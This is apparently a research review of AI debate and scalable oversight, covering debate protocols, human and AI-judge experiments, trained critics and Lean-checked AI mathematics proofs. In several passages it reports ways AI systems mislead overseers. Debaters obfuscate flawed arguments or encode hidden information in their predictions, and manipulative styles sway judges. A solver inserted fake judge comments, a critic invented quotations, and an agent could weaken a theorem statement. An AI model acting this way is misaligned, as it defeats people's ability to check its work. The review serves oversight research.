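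In the grid plan, Alice might claim that the network would survive the failure of any four of its 1,000 lines. There are about 41 billion such combinations. Bob might have good general reasons, such as a shortage of reserve capacity, to think that some combination would cause a blackout, without knowing which. Alice splits the combinations into two halves and says that both are safe. Bob has to guess which half contains the dangerous combination, and guess again at each of about 35 further halvings. If only one combination would cause a blackout, Bob almost never reaches it, and the judge sees that Alice is right about a harmless one.

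An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one, because it may also be long and an error in any part could ruin it. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 claims before it was half complete. At the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest opponent could also say that the argument must contain an error that was too hard to find. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking a random step exposes it only 0.1% of the time.

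The evidence that this strategy works in practice was informal. Barnes told AXRP that the team had written and looked over several such arguments, but had not firmly established that people could produce them at will. The team nevertheless concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find an error whenever the argument is wrong. Such an argument must be fairly short, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors.

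### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then go through them one by one. The honest side needs only slightly more computing than it takes to work out the answer, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

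The protocol also allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study as badly flawed. She has to predict what share of human raters would agree, say 75%. If Bob disputes the prediction, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. When a step involves chance, both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can choose the outcome, such as the weather in a simulation.

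The guarantee requires that small changes in people's answers have only small effects on the conclusion. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by at most *K*δ, where *K* is a constant. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*² and does not depend on the argument's length, but it can still be enormous. With *K* = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the ratings have to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. A less cautious formula would give a lower number, but still hundreds of thousands.

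Alice has to do more of the work. An AI system might solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, so the full argument would have a million steps. A debate that expanded only the step Bob disputed would need 2,000. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this advantage disappears if Bob cannot tell which of Alice's 1,000 steps is false, because Bob then has to expand them all.

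The same post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice could have found an error. In the grid example, Bob would secretly build a weakness into a similar network and ask Alice to find it. If Alice could not, Alice's failure to find a weakness in the real network would be little evidence that none exists. The idea works in some of the post's examples but not in others.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

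Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. Bob no longer has to find the false claim, only to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice splits the disputed claim into a few narrower ones.
2. Bob gives probabilities for their being true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one of the narrower claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
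4. The process repeats with that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

Alice earns points in each round by correctly saying whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low. The rules also compare that probability with the ones Bob later gives for the claim's parts, so Bob cannot change position unnoticed.

Suppose Alice offers ten claims, of which one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the overall conclusion is false. Alice cannot reliably find a claim where Bob is far off, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with computing power comparable to Alice's. However, their bound on the computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of claims in each split. It includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims, which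 is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice can now lose with a correct argument. If all ten of her claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, a dishonest Bob can give the same 90% probabilities and say that the conclusion is false. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, so it rejects both arguments. Alice is sure to win only if her argument meets a *stability* condition, which requires that when each narrower claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

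For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. The conclusion is wrong only if at least 15 of those 60 studies, or a quarter, are wrong. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study could therefore be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion needed all 60 studies to be right, ρ would be 60, because a single error in any of them would make it wrong.

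An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in its main theorem. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the overall probability that each claim is wrong.

An unstable argument makes debate less useful but not less safe, because Bob can still defeat false arguments. The loss of usefulness could be large for the grid plan. The claim "The country has enough generating capacity" may rest on many power stations, so that a few mistakes do not matter, but "No relay will trip at the wrong current" is true only if every relay is set correctly. Alice could know that the second claim is true and still lose, unless there is a more stable way to argue for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof-checking program for mathematical claims, which depend on every step, and keeping debate for claims that rest on a body of evidence.

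The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. A developer can use the guarantee to train honest debaters, but the grid judge can't use it to confirm that the verdict on this one plan is right.

### Choosing claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into parts and states which of them are true. If a few errors in the parts could too easily overturn the conclusion, Bob shows this and wins. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random for the next round, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which part is false.

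Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published studies support a claim, but most do not. She must have misclassified at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support, so checking one of those at random reveals an error at least a quarter of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single error could overturn the result, so Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out. If Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive to one mistake, Alice loses.

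With *d* rounds of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Repeating the debate raises that probability. The table shows the effort required when ρ is 4 and Alice splits each claim into 99 parts.

| Rounds of splitting | Claims in the full argument's last level | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 25% | 17 |
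| 3 | 970,299 | 1.6% | 293 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 0.1% | 4,714 |

Each debate ends with one human judgement. At five minutes each, 293 judgements would take the grid judge about 24 hours, within the 40 available. The 4,714 judgements needed for five rounds would take 393 hours. Debate greatly reduces the reading, but the amount still depends on how deep the argument goes.

Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives a guarantee for each individual question, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it only collects human judgements without assuming anything about how people make them. Further progress would have to exploit some regularity in the judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does this with a single AI and no opponent. Its method works if the conclusion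 would survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, though it is hard to see why they would.

### When the judge makes mistakes

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that showing the judge a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. Irving and colleagues worried especially about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right. They suggested combining several judges' verdicts, training judges, or giving more weight to those who do well on reasoning tests. Debate should work if judges are good enough, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether people are.

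Doubly-efficient debate tolerates random disagreement among raters, but not a mistake that most of them share. If 75% of engineers wrongly believe that a relay setting is safe, the rules reward Alice for predicting 75%, and the conclusion is wrong in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

Debate can also make a judge's rare mistakes matter more. Suppose a judge always wrongly rejects the same one in 1,000 correct steps. An argument with a million steps would contain about 1,000 of these. A step chosen at random would be one of them only 0.1% of the time, but a dishonest Bob who knew the judge's weaknesses could point to one in every debate.

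Repeating a debate also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge errs at random and rejects a true claim 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates in the table. The utility therefore could not treat a single loss as proof of a lie. It would have to distinguish the roughly three losses expected from an honest Alice from the seven or more expected from a dishonest one.

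### A correct verdict can still mislead

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still come away with other beliefs that a debater chose to plant. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually many honest ways to win. For example, Alice might correctly argue that the hospital's supply is safe, but always pick evidence that makes one equipment supplier look good. That evidence could influence the judge's choice of supplier a week later.

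Holland and colleagues analyse mathematically how a debater can reveal hidden information in doubly-efficient debate. One debater, Alice, has to predict how raters would answer, and any prediction within a small margin passes the check. She can shift every prediction slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Each shift is too small for the other debater, Bob, to challenge successfully, so Alice still wins. The information revealed grows with the square of the size of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate could reveal the fact almost completely.

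This measures what someone could learn from the transcript, not whether a person would notice it or be misled by it. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob look for predictions that lean the same way several rounds in a row. This limits how far Alice can skew the predictions but requires the judge to check more. Alice can still choose freely among true pieces of evidence, for example by picking those that favour the supplier.

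## Experiments in which people judge with AI debaters, advisers or critics

Experiments can show how often judges recognise a good objection when a debater raises it. A text like the grid plan has no answer key, so researchers use smaller tasks that have one and that put the judge at a similar disadvantage.

### Judging a story from quotations

In the experiments most similar to the grid plan, the judge never reads the text being debated. Julian Michael, who worked on several of them, describes the design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Each question is about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Two debaters who have the story argue for different answers, and the judge sees only their arguments and verified quotations from the story. People who have read the story supply the right answer, and a judge who guesses is right half the time.

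Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where a rater hears only one side.

Early experiments found no benefit from debate. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write arguments for a right and a wrong answer. People who had not read the whole text were no more accurate after reading the arguments, and adding a round of rebuttals did not help. They were more accurate when shown selected passages from the text without any arguments.

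Michael and colleagues (2023) used longer exchanges between skilled human debaters and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. They found no such advantage when GPT-4 debated instead. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results from AI debaters, with both people and AI models as judges. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, but used only AI judges.

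| Experiment | Judges | What the judge could read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | Arguments, but not the whole text | No gain from arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Arguments and quotations | 84% correct with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Arguments and quotations | 88% correct with debate, 60% without help |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | Arguments and quotations | 76% correct with debate, 48% without help |
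| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | AI models | Everything, on many of the tasks | No consistent gain over answering alone on those tasks |

Hiding the text changes the result because the debaters then know facts the judge lacks. For example, a quotation from the grid plan's maintenance schedule could show that a line is out of service in January, even if the argument around it is weak. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the gains in hidden-text experiments come from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better, because the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. Parrish and colleagues' finding that passages alone helped fits this explanation.

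The grid judge needs help finding two conflicting pages among 20,000 and then working out from them whether the solar equipment and the relays will cause a surge. Debate looks promising for the first task, but it is less clear that it helps with the second.

Comparing debate with consultancy also favours debate. Half the consultants argue for a wrong answer, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. If the consultant chose its own answer and was right 75% of the time, the same judge would score 75%.

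### Short debates on unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that most people know little about, instead of hiding a text from participants. The subjects included supersonic aircraft, exascale computing and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and dropped it as unviable.

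Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each of at most 100 words. The study recorded 507 human decisions. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after, with p-values corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants did | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
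| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The gain in the first row is probably real, but it may overstate the benefit. That group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would also have risen if participants had just guessed again. The two groups in the last rows read the same kind of debate and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The p-value of .028 compares the debate group's final score only with its own starting score, so it does not test the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy.

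Carro and colleagues have weak evidence for their claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. Participants in the third row read a debate about one aspect of a subject and then answered a question about another. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance. This was close to the 57.6% in the first row, but the uncertainty on the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better. A judge who learns from a debate that one line is overloaded may therefore be no better at judging the next line.

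Combining verdicts helped more than discussing them. When the researchers combined participants' individual answers into group votes, the share of correct group decisions rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident participants, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among people after a debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%.

Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the voters already have. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

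3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, the vote is right 61% of the time, but if each is right 41.3% of the time, the vote is right only 37% of the time. Voting is therefore worse than asking one judge when the judges are wrong more often than right. It also doesn't protect against a blind spot the judges share.

Participants' confidence after a debate was a better guide to whether they were right than the confidence of the code reviewers described earlier. Across participants who read a debate alone and those who then discussed it with other people, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were correct, so these judges' verdicts would have been more accurate if they had declined to give one when unsure. Only 27.6% of verdicts had a confidence of at least 85, and 25.0% of those were still wrong.

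The debates were also far simpler than a dispute about the grid plan. Each took about two and a half minutes to read, and the statements were about facts that required no long chain of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources and did not have specialists check them.

### Style and speaking order

Debaters may also win through the way they argue. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests this with detective stories that the judges had not read. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, and could use only facts from the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: repeating an early impression to fix it in the judge's mind, making the arguments longer, adding jargon, or adding logical fallacies. Each of the 369 judges read one six-turn debate and decided which suspect was guilty.

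The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants who saw a rewritten debate identified the side using the technique, and those who did were less likely to judge in its favour (48% versus 63%).

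Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the difference could be due to the order or to two of the stories being harder.

These debates were meant to be difficult. The innocent suspect in each was the one readers of the story had most often suspected, and the researchers kept only rewritten arguments that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The 8.6 points therefore show how much effect deliberate manipulation can have, not how often trained debaters would resort to it. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people who are better at such puzzles may pay more attention to physical evidence, so telling all judges to focus on it might not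 help.

### Advisers that are usually right

In ordinary use, an AI adviser gives its best answer, a setup researchers call open consultancy. Such an adviser is much harder to outperform than one that has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could improve on an AI they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

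In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made an initial guess and then questioned an AI chatbot for as long as they liked. When asked directly, the chatbot answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from about 56% to 71% after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the chatbot's answer every time.

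The AI was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions. Participants found the right answer to 72 of these but rejected about 100 of the AI's 576 correct answers, which accounts for the four-point difference. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had caught it contradicting itself, combined information from different replies, or done both. Catching contradictions would work less well against a model that is consistently wrong.

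Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a debate with one turn per side. They were 73% accurate overall and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly better on questions where the AI was wrong. That matters for the grid plan, where a wrong approval could do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. But Recchia and colleagues had not planned to compare the groups on those questions, and a second study with a different kind of help did not find a similar benefit.

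The second study gave people more time and a stronger incentive. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or up to 16 hours per person. Everyone saw the AI's answer and reasoning, and half also received an AI-written list of points to research, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Neither group improved on the AI alone, which scored 75%.

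Doing research even made participants more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that a participant confirms can make the conclusion seem more likely to be right. An engineer who verifies 50 facts in the grid plan could become overconfident in the plan in the same way.

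An extra group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held anyone back.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiments by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants overall may have done well by answering what they knew and accepting the AI's answer to the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, so it becomes less useful as models learn more.

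### Critics that point out flaws

A critic only looks for faults in an answer and leaves the judge to decide whether they matter. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise. The benefit to a judge depends on whether models' skill at criticising grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their answers.

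OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), an AI critic for computer code, caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than the model alone but, according to Jain and colleagues, did not perform better than it overall.

False alarms can keep a judge who has little time from reaching the real faults. Suppose a critic raises 1,000 objections to the grid plan, of which 100 are sound. At five minutes each, the judge can check 480 in 40 hours. If the judge picks them at random, about 48 will be sound, and roughly 52 faults that the critic found will remain in the plan. A critic that raised only 400 objections, 80 of them sound, would miss more faults but help this judge more, because the judge could check all of them in the 40 hours.

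### Dividing verdicts between people and AI

A developer can let an AI decide the cases where it is confident and send only the rest to people. Jain and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from AI answers. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence as accurate or inaccurate 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that matched the most common one.

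The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote among people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. Using the majority's answers for those 280 sentences gave a net gain of about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

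They then tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the difficult sentences and compared them with a group that had no assistance. Only one significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the search results and quoted evidence but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Showing people two AI explanations that argued for opposite verdicts, a debate with one turn per side, neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

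With evidence and a majority vote, people scored 84.5% on the 280 sentences, and the combined system scored 91.3%. Part of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a still later round, unassisted individuals scored 82.7% across all the sentences. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate. The help that works best for new reviewers may therefore not suit experienced ones.

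A larger study a year later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found it much harder to combine people and AI. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. People voting in groups of three were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

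In practice, nobody knows in advance whether to believe the person or the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models, confidence measures and forms of assistance. Even with the best rule for choosing between the two in each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The AI's stated confidence was too poor a guide. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

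Both kinds of assistance tested also reduced people's ability to correct the AI. One offered three possible answers in random order, each with a reason. The other split a question into smaller ones and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. On questions that the AI got wrong, unassisted groups answered correctly about 36% of the time, and assisted groups 21% or 22%. People correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without assistance, 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

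These comparisons may partly reflect differences between the groups of raters, but they show a danger in looking only at overall accuracy. With the smaller questions, people's total score rose from 62.5% to 64.5% because they agreed with the AI more often when it was right. A utility that looked only at that score would adopt the aid, and its engineers might then miss more of the AI's mistakes.

### When the judge is a weaker AI model

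Developers cannot ask a person to judge every answer in a training run, so some use a weaker AI model as the judge. Results with AI judges don't transfer directly to people. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models began with far more knowledge of the subjects than the human participants, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

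Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem and the solution. In the comparison, the first model defends its solution without a critic.

The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. In those three pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the results.

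In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain ability level. One clear objection may help the grid judge more than a long exchange, provided the judge checks the objection against the plan.

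### Training debaters against a judge

A debater trained to win learns to make whatever arguments win, true or not. In an early test, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this training made an AI judge about four percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to persuade the same kind of judge did not produce a similar gain.

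Later experiments trained models to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate, but a critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had more success at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) works like RLHF but with an AI model in place of the human rater. The researchers trained a single model to act as both solver and critic. A smaller model, which stayed fixed during training, judged each solution eight times. If it sided with the solver six of the eight times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to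 measure accuracy, not in the debate training.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Some solutions contained comments written as if by the judge, and the share that did reached about 90% by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

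With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy after the peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more useful than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked, and so could not stop training then.

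However, the critic did not become honest. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic rarely did so by the end, because it received more reward for objecting. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, although the reply also relied on capital letters and accusations.

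Such a critic would be awkward for a person to use. If it objects to nearly every solution, an objection is almost no evidence that the solution is wrong, and the judge has to examine each one. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree or disagree and was not trained to win, so its disagreement was more informative. A utility might want to use the trained solver's plan but have a differently trained critic review it.

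It may also be hard to train a critic to tell the judge the truth. Kenton and colleagues rewarded one critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Another critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty lay mainly in convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn well from it.

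These training results are most relevant to developers who use one generation of models to supervise the next, and are weaker evidence about people. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that a person facing a far more capable AI could fail in different ways. A critic that has learned to persuade a small language model may not give an engineer the information they need. The mathematics problems also had definite answers, while some of the grid judge's questions are about values.

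## Having a machine check the bulk while people check the statement

A critic can win by misleading the judge, but a working proof checker rejects a false step however persuasively it is argued. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe Lean's core as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from sources nobody needs to trust. An AI system may find a proof by luck or after a million failed attempts, but the kernel checks only whether each step of the finished proof follows from Lean's rules. It checks every step, while the judge in the cross-examination described earlier checks only one disputed step.

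A person still has to read the statement, because Lean cannot compare it with the theorem the reader had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

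People would notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the rule that √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 whenever *a* and *b* are at least 0. If an AI agent changes "at least 0" to "at least 1", Lean will still accept a proof, but the theorem will no longer cover *a* = ½.

The reader can skip the intermediate results because, as Mickus and Petkevičius explain, once the kernel accepts a complete proof, a strange or useless step cannot make the final statement false. A summary also spares the judge most of the text, but it may omit the detail that matters, whereas the kernel checks every detail. Besides checking the statement and its definitions, people need to confirm that the proof has no gaps (Lean lets users mark unfinished parts with the word "sorry") and adds no assumptions of its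 own. Lean can automatically list the assumptions behind a theorem.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, which solved 372 open problems. That was under 10% of the problems the model had tried, according to Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof checker catches this kind of mistake, but none of the three came with Lean code.

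About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the code did not always cover the paper's main claim. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not even state the main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked it.

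On 26 October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether any setting satisfies every rule. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs time that grows like 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above 0. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*.

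The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, as Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Stefan Szeider of TU Wien compared the Lean statement with the intended result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), and found that it stated that result correctly and that the weaker bound was still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Szeider also worked out that the algorithm just tries every possibility for any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules, a fact the paper does not state. No computer could store a puzzle large enough for the new method to help. The theorem is true, but a utility that hoped it would speed up the scheduling of repair crews would have read too much into the statement.

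A machine can do far more of the checking than people do, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November. It has 17 million lines. A person reading one line every five seconds, 40 hours a week, would need more than 11 years to finish. The statement takes only two lines, which are reproduced in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.

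Within a day, volunteers had checked the release in four ways, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

1. **The statement means what it should.** It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
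3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the export.

The last check matters because Lean has had a bug that could make it accept a false proof, and an AI system might exploit another such bug. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files the proof depends on matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition that the statement uses.

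The release also contains theorems about relatives of the zeta function, and some of their statements come from the release itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests those statements by removing or changing one clause at a time. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes zeros that would otherwise make the theorem false. This kind of testing is a good habit for anyone who has to approve a statement, because it shows what each clause contributes.

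### Statements that take thousands of lines

Some statements are themselves long. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so a Lean version of the question relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. Another AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. The grid judge's 40 hours would allow 26 seconds per line. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

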